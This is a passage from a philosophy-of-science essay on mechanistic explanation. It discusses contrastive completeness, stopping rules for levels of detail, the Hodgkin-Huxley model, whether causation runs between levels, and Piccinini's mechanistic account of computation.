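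Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon reported in 2003 that, in bacteria, a feed-forward loop of this kind delays a gene's response in one direction only. In 2005, Kalir, Mangan and Alon studied a loop in *Escherichia coli* that helps control the building of flagella, the filaments the bacterium uses to swim. There the influences of X and Y add up, so either can keep Z going, and the loop prolongs Z's activity after the signal stops. In a third kind of loop, Y switches Z off, which speeds up the response. All three loops have the same arrows between the same number of genes, but they affect the response differently. These results suggest that we can omit the chemistry, but have to specify whether each connection switches a gene on or off and how Z combines its inputs.

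In Levy and Bechtel's explanation, any three genes connected in this way will produce a delay, which is a stronger claim than the same one about three named genes. A defender of detail might say that an account that included the proteins would explain just as much, because it would still contain the pattern of connections. But that account would leave out the information that the delay doesn't depend on which genes are connected.

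Some biologists have asked whether motifs are common because they are useful or only because they are a by-product of how networks grow. That question is about the motifs' history and doesn't affect the explanation of what a given loop does.

### Completeness for a stated contrast

Craver and Kaplan replied to the critics in a paper of 2020. They hold that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on a contrast. We never simply ask why something happened, on their view, but why it happened rather than something else. Kohar quotes two of their definitions, in which P is the phenomenon and P′ the alternative:

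- **Salmon-completeness** (after the philosopher Wesley Salmon). The complete mechanism for a contrast includes every factor in the system's makeup that bears on why P occurs and not P′, and it includes nothing else.
- **More relevant details are better.** If one model contains more of the relevant details about that mechanism than another does, it explains P versus P′ better, other things being equal.

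Kohar illustrates the idea with a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour. If we ask why it is moving at that speed rather than standing still, we can answer that the engine is running and in gear. Those facts don't explain why it is doing 90 rather than 88, because they would be true at either speed. To explain that, we need to know about a slightly open throttle or a gentle slope. An answer to the first question can be complete without mentioning the slope.

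This reply answers the objection that mechanists must want every detail. But Matej Kohár, first alone and later with Beate Krickel, argues that it creates three problems for anyone who holds, as Craver does, that explanations are mechanisms in the world.

The odd ontology problem is that a car's travelling at 90 *rather than 88* doesn't seem to be a further event beyond its travelling at 90. The multiplication problem is that each contrast would have its own mechanism, so one car would contain an unlimited number of mechanisms, many of them in exactly the same place. The ontic completeness problem is that it is unclear what it could mean for a mechanism itself, rather than a description of it, to be complete, because the factors that distinguish 90 from 88 would not be enough to move a car.

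Kohar's solution is to treat the contrasts as part of our questions. On this view, each broadly defined phenomenon has one mechanism, which people describe more or less fully, and they use the description to answer contrastive questions. Eric Hochstein similarly thinks that disputes about mechanisms in general arise partly because people confuse mechanisms, representations of mechanisms and explanations.

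Krickel and colleagues explain the resulting procedure with an example in which a neuron's electrical pulse always peaks at 30 millivolts and we want to know why it doesn't peak higher.

1. Find everything that constitutes the pulse in this neuron.
2. Find the mechanisms that would produce higher peaks.
3. Among these, pick the one most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between the two that are shared by all the mechanisms with higher peaks.

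Kohár and Krickel measure similarity by counting the changes needed to turn one thing into another. For example, turning "gate" into "grates" takes two inserted letters. The fourth step removes differences found in only one alternative, such as whatever would produce a peak of exactly 35 millivolts.

The terms in the final list may be very abstract. Krickel and colleagues discuss a study of Alzheimer's disease by Yu and others, who recorded magnetic signals from patients' brains, divided each brain into 90 regions, and measured how strongly the regions' activity was synchronised in five frequency bands. The hubs, which are the regions best connected in healthy people, were the most disrupted in patients, and patients whose hubs had lost more connections had lower cognitive scores. Krickel and colleagues argue that "the hubs are damaged" is the right answer to why some patients have cognitive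 deficits and others do not. A list of each patient's connections would add nothing relevant, because the connections differ from patient to patient. As they acknowledge, the study found only correlations, so this is an explanation only if the damage to hubs causes the deficits.

### Trying the procedure on neurotransmitter release

The procedure gives a surprising result for the neuron. Suppose we ask why the neuron releases transmitter when its dendrites receive some, rather than releasing nothing. It might release nothing because its receptors, sodium channels or calcium channels are blocked, or because its SNARE proteins are missing. The only thing these failures have in common is that, at the end of the chain, no vesicle fuses with the membrane. By the fourth step, then, the complete explanation is that vesicles fuse rather than not. This is hardly more than a description of release,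 and it leaves out everything the textbooks consider important.

Kohar's earlier version avoids this result. It requires only some set of components such that replacing them with others would produce one of the alternatives. "Because the calcium channels open rather than staying shut" is then a good answer, but the corresponding answer about receptors is good too, so there is no longer one complete explanation.

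We could instead choose a narrower contrast and ask why a healthy neuron released transmitter now rather than a moment ago, when nothing had reached its dendrites. The differences then include binding, depolarisation and calcium entry, which the textbook describes. The textbook account is probably best understood as a collection of answers to many contrastive questions. Kohar similarly points out that scientists use one model for many contrasts. But if so, we can use a contrast to judge whether a single answer is complete, but not whether the whole textbook account is.

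### Why the next level down does not always help

Kohár and Krickel also raise what they call a vertical version of the objection. Suppose calcium entry is relevant to our chosen contrast. Calcium enters through channels, and what a channel's parts do is also relevant, since changing what they do would change whether calcium enters. If adding relevant details makes an explanation better, we should add those parts, then their parts, and so on down to quarks. Choosing a contrast removes irrelevant details at each level, but it gives us no reason to stop at any particular level.

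Their solution is to stop at "crucial points of intervention", where someone could produce the intended phenomenon with the least effort. For spatial memory, for example, this would exclude quarks, because nobody could improve a rat's memory by adjusting them one at a time. Krickel and colleagues observe that the original proposal gives little detail on what counts as least effort, and think the answer may depend on practical matters such as the available tools.

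The rule works well at first for neurotransmitter release. An experimenter can stop release by removing calcium from the fluid around the cell or blocking the calcium channels, without rearranging atoms. But a minute dose of botulinum toxin also stops release, by cutting SNARE proteins. The rule then requires the explanation to include those proteins, although it could have stopped at docking and fusion before anyone had the toxin.

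If effort depends on the tools available, a new drug could make an old explanation incomplete, which seems odd. We could perhaps avoid this by measuring effort as the size of the change to the mechanism, but that would again favor lower-level explanations, because the smallest changes are usually changes to the smallest parts. The rule is more convincing as advice about where to look than as a definition of completeness.

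### Bad explanations that meet the standards

Franklin-Hall thinks that the mechanists' difficulties with levels begin earlier, with their standards for causes and parts.

Some mechanists say that causes are things that engage in productive activities, but deny that anything general distinguishes such activities from mere accompaniments. They therefore have little to say against an explanation that cites the trembling of the membrane, except that competent scientists wouldn't give it. Mechanists who adopt Woodward's account of causation can exclude the trembling. Franklin-Hall doesn't object to this, but points out that they borrowed this part of their theory, so their own contribution must come from what they say about parts and levels.

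Craver gives several conditions for being a real part. Independent methods should be able to detect the part, people should be able to manipulate it to affect other things, and it should exist under normal conditions. A quarter of a neuron meets all three. Craver also requires a part to have a stable cluster of properties. If any degree of stability is enough, a quarter of a neuron meets this condition too, but if the greatest possible stability is required, only fundamental particles meet it.

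Franklin-Hall tries to repair this condition on the mechanists' behalf, suggesting that the relevant properties of a part may need to be stable wherever the behaviour of the whole is stable. For example, an ion channel that unfolded at a temperature where the neuron still worked could not explain how the neuron worked at that temperature. This requirement seems right, but it doesn't exclude quarter-neurons, because a quarter-neuron keeps its disposition to pass the signal on for as long as the neuron works, even though it changes in many other ways as its molecules move about.

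Craver's best-known test is mutual manipulability. A part is a component if changing it can change what the whole does, and if activating the whole can change what the part does. Disabling a quarter-neuron prevents transmitter release, and exposing the dendrites to transmitter changes the state of every quarter, so quarter-neurons count as components by this test. One could instead accept whichever parts scientists in the field accept, but Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species.

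Without an account of components, we can't define an immediate component or the level just below a phenomenon. Many mechanists hold that we should explain each mechanism by its immediate components, and explain those components separately. Franklin-Hall calls this the cascade view and raises a further difficulty for it, the stop problem. Mechanists reject black boxes because we learn more by looking inside, so they need to explain why we wouldn't learn still more by looking inside the components. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober has argued that the worst one can say of lower-level detail is that it "explains too much".

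These tests miss one objection to the quarter-neuron account. Unlike the textbook account, the quarter-neuron account doesn't let us work out what would happen if there were no calcium outside the cell. It therefore lets us answer fewer questions about what would happen if things were different, and Woodward judges explanations by how many of these questions they let us answer. But an atom-by-atom account would let us answer even more of them than the textbook does, so a standard that counts them would exclude explanations that are too coarse but favour ones that are too fine.

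Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's theory places too few constraints on which variables an explanation may use. As a result, the theory either cannot favour high-level explanations at all or favours ones that are far too abstract.

### Woodward's and Strevens's rules for stopping

Woodward's answer relies on conditional irrelevance. Let *U* be a higher-level variable, *L* the lower-level variables that underlie it, and *E* the effect. *L* is irrelevant to *E* conditional on *U* if, once an intervention has fixed *U*, changing *L* in any way compatible with that value of *U* makes no difference to *E*. An explanation in terms of *U* is then at least as good as one in terms of *L*.

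Suppose that every voltage above 2 volts in the adder counts as a one. If a wire carries a one, the sum is the same whether the voltage is 3.1 or 4.7 volts. In the neuron, calcium channels respond to the voltage across the membrane, and their response hardly depends on whether sodium ions or an experimenter's electrode produced that voltage. This is a good reason to speak of depolarisation rather than an influx of sodium. But the total amount of calcium in the terminal isn't enough to determine the timing of release, which also depends on how far the vesicles are from the channels.

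The rule has two limitations. First, we can use it to tell when we lose nothing by staying at a higher level, but not whether we gain anything. Kohár and Krickel point out that it suits someone who takes the lowest level as the default and asks when a higher one is as good, whereas a mechanist starts from the phenomenon and asks when to stop going down. Second, variables that nobody would want can satisfy the rule. We could define "readiness" as 1 whenever the neuron's condition is one that leads to release, and 0 otherwise. Everything else about the neuron is irrelevant conditional on readiness, but explaining release by saying that the neuron was ready just appeals to another dormitive virtue.

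Strevens has a rule that excludes such variables. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule starts with a full physical description of an event's causes, from which the event follows. We then delete or weaken each statement wherever the event still follows from what is left. The remaining statements describe the factors that make a difference. To explain why a window broke, for example, we don't need the rock's exact path, only that something heavy and fast enough struck the glass. To explain release, we could replace the positions of the calcium ions with the statement that enough calcium reached the docked vesicles.

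Strevens requires cohesion to prevent statements from becoming too weak. The different ways a statement could be true must be neighbours in terms of fundamental physics. "A rock or a sonic boom reached the window" fails this test. "The neuron was ready" presumably fails too, since very many different conditions could make it true.

Cohesion also counts against some explanations that scientists value. Ecologists use the same equations for the populations of many pairs of predators and prey. These include lions and zebras as well as spiders and flies, and the two pairs are not physically close. Strevens allows explanations like this within a "framework", where we take for granted that certain parts do what they do. But he thinks we could in principle deepen them by explaining those parts. Angela Potochnik objects that the scientists who use the equations don't seem to find them shallow. It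 is also unclear how to judge closeness. Strevens counts wings of different materials and flexibility as similar enough, but seems to need two almost identical rocks, thrown a moment apart, to count as different.

Strevens's rule is therefore mainly a guide to horizontal abstraction. We can use it to decide which details to drop, but it doesn't support the cascade view. We may treat an ion channel as a black box when explaining release, yet on this account the explanation would be deeper if it included how the channel works.

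### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along an axon. Philosophers still disagree about whether it explains the pulse. The main equation describes how the voltage *V* across a patch of membrane changes:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*(Na) *m*³*h* (*V* − *E*(Na)) − *g*(K) *n*⁴ (*V* − *E*(K)) − *g*(L) (*V* − *E*(L))

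*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is any current an experimenter injects. The other terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak current. Each *g* is the maximum conductance for its current, and each *E* is the voltage at which that current would stop.

The variables *m*, *h* and *n* range from 0 to 1 and describe how open the membrane is to sodium and potassium. Each changes with the voltage, as in this equation for *n*:

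d*n*/d*t* = α(*V*)(1 − *n*) − β(*V*)*n*

Hodgkin and Huxley obtained α and β by fitting curves to their measurements of the squid's giant axon. They pictured potassium as passing through the membrane only where four independent particles were all in the right position. If each particle has a chance *n* of being in that position, the chance that all four are is *n*⁴. When *n* is one half, potassium flows at only a sixteenth of the maximum rate, which helps explain why the flow starts slowly.

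Craver calls Hodgkin and Huxley's model a mechanism sketch. It describes changes in the membrane that we now attribute to channels, but not how the channels open and close. Craver thinks "channel" was a filler term at the time, a placeholder for something scientists would identify later. Arnon Levy replied in 2014 that Hodgkin and Huxley deliberately abstracted from molecules, and that their model explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of a great many small events. In a passage Kohar quotes, Levy complains that mechanists have no category for a model that is "deliberately 'sketchy'".

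We can settle part of this dispute by specifying the contrast we want to explain. Suppose we ask why the pulse in a squid's axon stays below about 50 millivolts rather than rising further. It does so because sodium stops flowing in at that voltage, however many channels are open. The voltage depends on the ratio of sodium outside the cell to sodium inside, and halving the concentration outside would lower it by about 17 millivolts at room temperature. To explain this we need the equations and the concentrations, but not the shape of a protein.

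Suppose we ask why the membrane lets sodium in, rather than keeping it out, when the inside of the cell becomes less negative. The fitted curves only describe this behavior, so for this question the model is a phenomenal model, and Craver is right that something is missing. A satisfactory answer has to mention the charged part of the channel protein that moves when the voltage changes.

It is harder to say whether this protein belongs in an explanation of the pulse itself. If we hold fixed how the membrane's openness to each ion depends on voltage and time, the structure of the channels makes no further difference to the pulse, so Levy's position is sound by Woodward's rule. But we can't use the equations to predict how a mutation in the channel would alter the pulse until somebody has measured new values of α and β. Anyone who counts the effect of a mutation as part of what needs explaining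 about the pulse has a reason to move to a lower level of description.

Hodgkin and Huxley's model also matched a structure they could not have known about. The potassium channel consists of four subunits, each with its own voltage sensor, which fits their picture of four particles. They remarked that a fifth or sixth power might have matched their measurements better than the fourth power they used, but they did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

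## Whether causes can run between levels

Neuroscientists often say that ion channels cause a neuron to fire or, in the other direction, that doing a task causes a brain region to become active. If causes run between levels like this, an explanation that leaves out a level also leaves out some of the causes.

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, argue that causes don't run between levels of mechanism. They deny that a whole has effects on its own components, or that the components have effects on the whole. They accept that wholes have other effects. Engineers, for example, build new devices out of old parts, and the devices do things that no single part could do.

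### The argument from overlap

The main argument has two premises:

1. A cause and its effect must be distinct, which means that they are not the same event and do not overlap.
2. What a component does is part of what the whole does.
3. So the activity of a whole and the activity of its component are not distinct.
4. So neither one causes the other.

For the first premise they quote the philosopher David Lewis, who thought it absurd to say that speaking a whole sentence causes the speaker to say its first half. Similarly, when the arithmetic unit adds 6 and 3, the adding doesn't cause the second full adder to carry a one, because that carry is a stage of the adding. The arrival of two ones at the second full adder causes the carry. The second premise follows from the definition of levels of mechanism, so the argument doesn't apply to other kinds of levels.

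Craver and Bechtel give further reasons to doubt that a whole and its components can cause changes in each other. On some theories, a cause passes something on to its effect, such as electric charge. But a whole already has whatever charge its components have, so nothing needs to pass between them. Also, if a change in the whole and a change in a component happened at the same instant and each caused the other, neither could happen until the other had. A short delay might avoid this problem, but causation usually runs in one direction. The height of the sun determines the length of a shadow, for example, but lengthening the shadow doesn't move the sun. A whole and its components, by contrast, depend on each other.

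Craver and Bechtel grant that none of these arguments is decisive, since someone could adopt a theory on which causes may overlap with their effects. But that person would be using "cause" for a relation that "component" already describes. Craver and Bechtel borrow an example of this confusion from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. A Betty Crocker cookbook correctly explains that a microwave oven speeds up the molecules in food, but it adds that the molecules then rub together and produce heat by friction. The faster motion already is the heat, so there is no further step to explain.

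### Hal's tennis match

Craver and Bechtel still have to explain why claims of causation between levels often seem true. In one of their examples, Hal starts to play tennis and his muscle cells begin to use more glucose. The activity of the whole person seems to have changed the chemistry inside his cells.

Nerve signals make Hal's muscles contract. The contractions convert ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, into ADP. The extra ADP can accept phosphate at a late stage of the pathway that breaks down glucose. This lets the earlier stages proceed, and more glucose enters the pathway.

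Every step here is an ordinary cause acting on something other than itself. The nerve signals and contractions are also part of playing tennis. "Tennis changed Hal's glucose metabolism" is therefore short for a claim about composition (the signals are part of the playing) and a claim about causation (the signals led to the change in metabolism). Craver and Bechtel call this combination a mechanistically mediated effect.

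The same analysis applies to causes that seem to run upwards. Suppose a general dies of a heart attack. Her heart stops delivering oxygen and her other organs stop working. Their failure constitutes her death, so nothing further has to happen for her to die.

This translation is only as good as the mechanistic account behind it. Craver and Bechtel also discuss the film *Citizen Kane*, in which a man remembers all his life the day he lost his mother and his sled. They sketch how the loss might have changed synapses in his hippocampus and cortex, but they have to assume that neuroscientists can explain mechanistically what a memory means to someone. They reply that anyone who rejects this assumption must also deny that the meaning is at a higher mechanistic level than the neurons, so the argument about levels would not apply to it.

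### Large things acting on small things

A virus can also kill a general, who is far larger, but this is an ordinary case of one thing affecting another because the virus is not a component of any mechanism in her body. The same is true when a larger thing affects a smaller one, as when an army tramples a plant or a fan that cools the arithmetic unit affects a single gate.

The phrase "causation between levels" therefore covers two cases. Craver and Bechtel's argument rules out a whole acting on its own component, but it allows a large thing to act on a small thing outside it, and an earlier activity of a whole to affect one of its parts later. For example, yesterday's tennis match can cause a muscle fibre to repair itself today, because the repair is not part of the match.

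### Testing whether a part is a component

Experiments on mechanisms closely resemble tests for causes between levels. The roundworm *C. elegans* backs up when someone taps its head, and a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML helps it do so. An experimenter can find this out with bottom-up experiments, by disabling the neuron to see whether the worm still backs up, or stimulating it to see whether the worm moves without a tap. In a top-down experiment, the experimenter taps the worm and records what the neuron does.

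Craver's mutual manipulability test requires that intervening on the part changes the whole and vice versa, since either result alone could mislead us. For example, blood flow in the brain increases when people perform a mental task, but they could still perform it if someone prevented the increase. Craver concludes that the increase is not a component of the mechanism for the task.

The difficulty is that an intervention on one thing, in Woodward's sense, may affect a second thing only by way of the first. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that no intervention on a whole can meet this condition with respect to its components. They use the example of a mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, their tissue collapses, and these events together constitute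 the movement. The movement can't change unless at least one of these events changes too. So anything that changes the movement must also change a component, which could happen in three ways:

- The intervention changes the movement, and the movement changes the component.
- The intervention changes the component, and the component changes the movement.
- The intervention changes both, by separate routes.

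The first two require causation between a whole and its component. In the third, the intervention affects the component without going through the whole, so it violates Woodward's condition. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed" because it changes more than its target. Touching the plant is fat-handed, and so is every other way of making it move.

Romero states the conflict more directly in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015). Craver and two colleagues later reconstructed the argument this way. If an ideal intervention on one thing can change another, the first is a cause of the second. Craver's test requires changing components by intervening on wholes, so wholes must be causes of their components, which Craver denies.

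How serious this problem is depends on whether a part must pass the test to be a component. Baumgartner and Gebharter think it must. Since no part could ever pass, their view implies that nothing is a component of anything. Craver says that passing is sufficient but not necessary. This avoids the absurd conclusion, but the test still can't be used to identify components.

Woodward later relaxed his definition so that an intervention on a whole may also change whatever the whole consists of. Parts can then pass Craver's test, but Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that the relaxed definition also implies that wholes and components cause each other. They propose that if nobody can change the whole without also changing some of its parts, the best explanation may be that the parts constitute it. Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini later developed this idea into the No De-Coupling theory. In this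 theory, as Şerban and Holm describe it in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, constitution explains why we can't break the link between a mechanism and its components.

### Replacing the whole with its input and output

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that the critics have misdescribed the experiments. Someone who taps a worm's head intervenes on the input that starts the worm backing up, not on the whole process. The experimenter then records what a neuron does and how the worm moves. The tap, the neuron's firing and the movement are distinct events, so we can test for causal relations among them in the usual way.

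Their revised test has four conditions:

1. **Inhibition.** If we supply the input but prevent the part from acting, the output changes or fails to occur.
2. **Stimulation.** If we make the part act, the output occurs.
3. **Activation.** If we supply the input and the output occurs, the part acts.
4. **Matching.** The part does the same kind of thing, to a similar degree, in all three experiments.

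The fourth condition excludes some misleading results. Suppose the ALML neuron responds to a tap with rhythmic bursts, and an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the neuron steadily at 80 pulses a second. This doesn't show that the bursts make the worm turn. Similarly, strong stimulation can kill the neuron, but it would be wrong to infer that brushing the worm's head with a hair kills the neuron because it makes the neuron fire faster.

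We can apply a version of the test to the wire that takes the carry from the second column of the adder to the third. When we add 6 and 3, the wire carries a one, and cutting it makes the sum wrong. If we force a one onto the wire while adding 4 and 3, the output is 11 instead of 7. The carry lies causally between the input and the output, and Craver and colleagues hold that this is what it is to be a component. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already proposed a similar account, but concluded that some relations between levels are causal.

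The new test avoids the original objection, but Craver and colleagues acknowledge that some components fail it. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one may have no effect. The bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals, is part of how the bicycle works, but we can't drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that this gives up one of Craver's original aims, to tell components from everything else. The blood-flow example supports their objection. Preventing the increase in blood flow doesn't stop the task, but removing one kidney doesn't stop the regulation of the blood either. We could distinguish the two cases by removing both kidneys, but the test includes no rule for when to try a combination like that.

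They also object that the test no longer involves the whole. Tapping the worm changes an input, whereas changing the phenomenon itself would mean changing how inputs lead to outputs, perhaps by rewiring the worm's brain. The test therefore identifies only intermediate causes, and they conclude that constitutive explanation has become a kind of causal explanation. Craver and colleagues can answer, correctly, that the process of backing up still consists of the steps between the tap and the movement, but any causal chain consists of the steps between its start and its end. Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons also seem to pass the revised test, because each quarter lies causally between the arrival of transmitter and its release. So even if the revision makes the experiments coherent, it doesn't determine which parts to use.

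Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, suggested keeping the whole in the test and accepting that interventions on it are fat-handed. They require the intervention to change only one thing directly at each level. For example, an amplifier might have two transistors whose separate gains add up to its total gain. If we raise the first transistor's gain by 3 decibels and change nothing else inside, the total rises by 3 decibels at the same moment. Something inside must constitute that rise, and only the first transistor's gain has changed, so it must be a component of the total. This reasoning is sound for an amplifier with a known circuit, but in a brain it would be hard to establish that an intervention had changed only one thing.

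### Rolls's argument from timing

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls also thinks that causes operate only within levels, but argues mainly from timing. *A Neuroscience Levels of Explanation Approach to the Mind and the Brain* (2021) describes what happens when a primate sees a face. Neurons in the first visual area of the cortex start to fire after 30 to 40 milliseconds. Activity then passes through a series of areas, about 15 milliseconds apart, and reaches the front of the inferior temporal cortex after 90 to 100 milliseconds. These delays, together with the anatomy and the effects of damage, are evidence that each area drives the next. But there is no such delay between neural activity in the last area and recognition of the face. Rolls infers that the neural activity doesn't cause the recognition, and that the two terms describe the same process.

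Rolls compares this to a computer that adds *a* to *b*. The logic gates carry out the program step as it happens, rather than responding to it afterward. This comparison mixes two kinds of level. The gates are components of the arithmetic unit, but the program and the hardware are closer to Marr's levels of analysis, since they are different descriptions of the same activity.

In *Mind Causality* (2021), Rolls proposes three conditions for causation in brains and computers. The cause and effect must pass tests by intervention, be at the same level of explanation, and occur in the right order, which we can check in the brain on a scale of about 10 milliseconds. Rolls adds the second condition because any intervention on a mental event would also change a brain event, so interventions alone might suggest that one causes the other. But this condition assumes that causes don't cross levels, so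 it needs a separate argument.

Timing provides some support, though less than overlap does. The rising phase of an action potential begins before the pulse is over, but as Craver and colleagues point out, it doesn't cause the pulse, because it is part of the pulse. The timing argument also gives no reason to deny that separate things of different sizes can affect each other. Woodward has suggested that an animal's social rank can change which of its genes are active. Rolls replies that the real causes are events such as losing fights and the response of certain neurons to losing. Craver and Bechtel need not reject Woodward's claim if the activity of those genes is not part of what makes up the animal's rank.

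Rolls is more persuasive about laws that describe whole networks. In some networks, neurons excite one another through connections that store memories, and the network can recall a whole memory from a fragment. The number of memories that such a network can store and recall is roughly

*p* = *kC* / [*a* ln(1/*a*)]

Here *C* is the number of connections each neuron receives from others in the network, *a* is the proportion of neurons active in each memory (if neurons are either active or silent), and *k* is a constant of about 0.2 to 0.3. With 12,000 connections and 2 per cent of neurons active, the limit is around 36,000 memories.

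This law describes the combined result of interactions between neurons and is not an additional cause that acts on them from above to prevent them from storing more. Rolls argues that when researchers simulate such a network, they program only how neurons affect one another, and recall still fails when there are too many memories, even though no instruction checks their number against the law.

### Whether composition avoids reduction

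If components don't cause what a whole does, the whole may seem in some sense independent of them. Molina Marchese (2026), in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations*, considers this as a way for mechanists to avoid reducing the mind to the brain. On this view, causes would operate within each level, composition would connect the levels, and the mind would belong to the whole system rather than to any particular mechanism in it.

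Molina Marchese argues that this doesn't work because of how mechanists explain things. They divide a capacity into operations, locate each operation in a part of the brain, and treat the organised parts as the capacity itself. To explain memory in general, and not just one person's memory on one occasion, they need type identities, claims that a kind of mental state is the same thing as a kind of brain state. Such claims are reductive whether or not causes cross levels. They also face the familiar objection that different mechanisms may be able to produce the same mental state. Molina Marchese concludes that mechanists should give up their reductive commitments and accept, among other things, that psychological properties can affect lower levels.

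The negative part of this argument is correct, since composition doesn't establish independence. Craver and Bechtel assume that lower-level mechanisms explain all higher-level causes, which many people would already call reduction. But it is less clear that mechanists need type identities. This arithmetic unit's addition consists of what its gates do, but addition in general is not the operation of electronic gates, since a machine made of water pipes can also add. Craver and colleagues offer their account only for particular events and leave extending it to general types for later work. Molina Marchese's objection therefore applies mainly to mechanists who identify a general capacity, such as memory, with one kind of brain mechanism.

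### What an explanation loses with a level

If Craver and Bechtel are right, a description of the adder that omits its gates leaves out facts about composition (what the adding consists of and how the gates affect one another) but no causes of the adding. Although the gates help to cause the final output, the description includes the full adders they make up, so it still gives a cause for each stage.

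An explanation can also omit causes that lie outside the chosen hierarchy. A description of how one neuron makes another fire across a synapse may leave out the electric fields of other nearby neurons. Describing the synapse's molecules as well would not fix this, because the fields are not part of the synapse at any level.

If we describe neurotransmitter release without its proteins, we leave out both part of what release consists of and how botulinum toxin prevents it. We can still say that the toxin prevents release, but not that it does so by cutting some of those proteins. To explain this, we would need to add the protein level and also the toxin, which is not a component of the release mechanism.

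These conclusions about causes leave open whether a single computation can involve variables from two levels, because a rule can relate a whole to its component without implying that either causes the other.

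## Which processes count as computations

People can model almost any process mathematically, including the weather and the digestion of food. If that were enough to make a process a computation, almost every process would count as one, and it would be pointless to ask which computations a description leaves out. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has a stricter account, which defines computing in terms of mechanisms and their components.

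### Piccinini's mechanistic account

On Piccinini's account, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism with the function of manipulating medium-independent vehicles according to a rule.

A function here is a regular contribution to some goal of an organism. A heart pumps blood, makes a noise and produces electrical signals, but Fuentes explains in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms* that only pumping helps the animal survive, so pumping is its function. The goal can also be one that people happen to have, such as getting sums right. Planets have no function, so the solar system doesn't compute its own orbits. Functions also allow for mistakes, so an adder with a cut carry wire counts as adding badly rather than as correctly computing something else.

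A vehicle is a variable inside the system, or a value of that variable, such as a bit. A rule is a mapping from inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs. A system can follow a rule without containing a statement of it, as a full adder does with its two Boolean rules.

A process is medium-independent when we can state its rule without naming the physical material that carries it out. This requires more than being able to build the same device in several ways. A mousetrap can use a spring or a laser detector that drops a cage, but it is not medium-independent because every version has to catch a mouse. A device that raises one number to the power of another can also have many designs, and it qualifies as medium-independent since the numbers can be voltages, gear positions or anything else with enough distinguishable states.

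Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argue that neural signals qualify because they depend mostly on the rate and timing of a neuron's pulses, which a silicon chip could reproduce. Corey Maley objects that this standard is too easy to meet. A cylinder lock responds only to the pattern of heights along a key, whatever the key's material, so the lock would seem to compute. Maley thinks that if we tighten the standard to require rules that somebody has already specified in medium-independent terms, neural processes will fail it too. One could reply that a lock's function is to hold a door shut, which only a solid bolt can do. But this reply works less well for a lock that only sends a signal, so the boundary between processes that compute and those that don't is not sharp.

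### The lowest components that compute

A computer's arithmetic unit consists of full adders, which consist of gates, and all of these compute. On Piccinini's account, the gates are primitive computing components, which means their parts don't compute. A transistor in a gate switches on and off, and its states serve as the gate's inputs and outputs, but it does not itself perform a logical operation. We can still explain how the gate works in terms of its transistors, but this explanation is mechanistic and no longer computational, because we have to describe currents and materials. Other parts of a computer, such as its fan, help it run without computing at any level.

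On this account, the primitive components are the lowest level at which computation occurs. Processes below that level are part of how the computation is carried out and don't count as further computations.

However, the position of the floor depends partly on the vocabulary we use to take a system apart. Fuentes points out that we can analyse digital computation into logic gates or into the cells of a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell changes according to the states of its neighbours. In the best-known automaton, Conway's Game of Life, a certain pattern of 2,048 by 2,048 cells behaves like one larger cell that updates every 35,328 steps. A grid of these patterns also runs the Game of Life, and we can repeat the construction indefinitely. The same rule then operates at many levels of one mechanism, so we can't say that the computation happens at just one of them.

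Fuentes therefore treats components as basic only relative to a class of systems and a way of decomposing them. This also fills a gap in the experimental tests for components. The revised test of Craver and colleagues picks out transistors in an electronic gate and vacuum tubes in an older machine, but it gives no reason to ignore the difference. To supply one, Fuentes also requires computational explanations to use a small stock of general components that investigators can combine to explain many different systems.

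### How a mechanism can process something abstract

Daniel Hutto and colleagues think Piccinini's account rests on a confusion. Mechanisms are concrete, but Piccinini defines their vehicles by abstract properties. We understand how a neuron can respond to ions, they argue, but we have no idea how it could manipulate something abstract. Kuokkanen calls this the abstraction problem.

Kuokkanen and Rusanen answered that "abstract" has two meanings. Numbers are abstract in the sense that they have no location and cause nothing, and if bits were like that, no wire could carry one. A description is abstract in the sense that it leaves out details. Saying that a wire carries a one is abstract in this second sense, because it describes the wire's voltage in less detail.

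This seems to be the right answer to Hutto and colleagues' question, but it raises another. If abstraction happens only in our descriptions, perhaps whether something computes is also up to us. Kuokkanen replies that an abstract description can still be objective if it picks out a real structure. On this view, physical and computational descriptions apply to the same level of a mechanism. We get from the physical description to the computational one by horizontal abstraction, which leaves out physical detail without moving to a higher level. A transistor's voltage, for example, is not part of the bit in the way that a gate is part of an adder.

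*No computation without implementation?* (Kuokkanen, 2022) raises a difficulty for this view. Omitting a transistor's colour, size and weight gives us a simpler physical description, but it is still about currents. Leaving out more detail never gives us a 0 or a 1 by itself. We also have to agree that a current within a certain range counts as a 1.

Kersten (2024), in *An idealised account of mechanistic computation*, takes this to show that computational description is idealisation rather than abstraction. Kersten uses "idealisation" to cover more than deliberate falsehood. Abstraction selects some features of a system, and idealisation treats those features in a special way to suit a theory, as when geneticists treat a finite population as infinite. Someone who describes a logic gate first selects the states of its transistors, then treats them as digits, as the theory of computation requires.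 The physical world limits what we can treat this way, since a transistor that couldn't hold two distinguishable states could not carry a bit.

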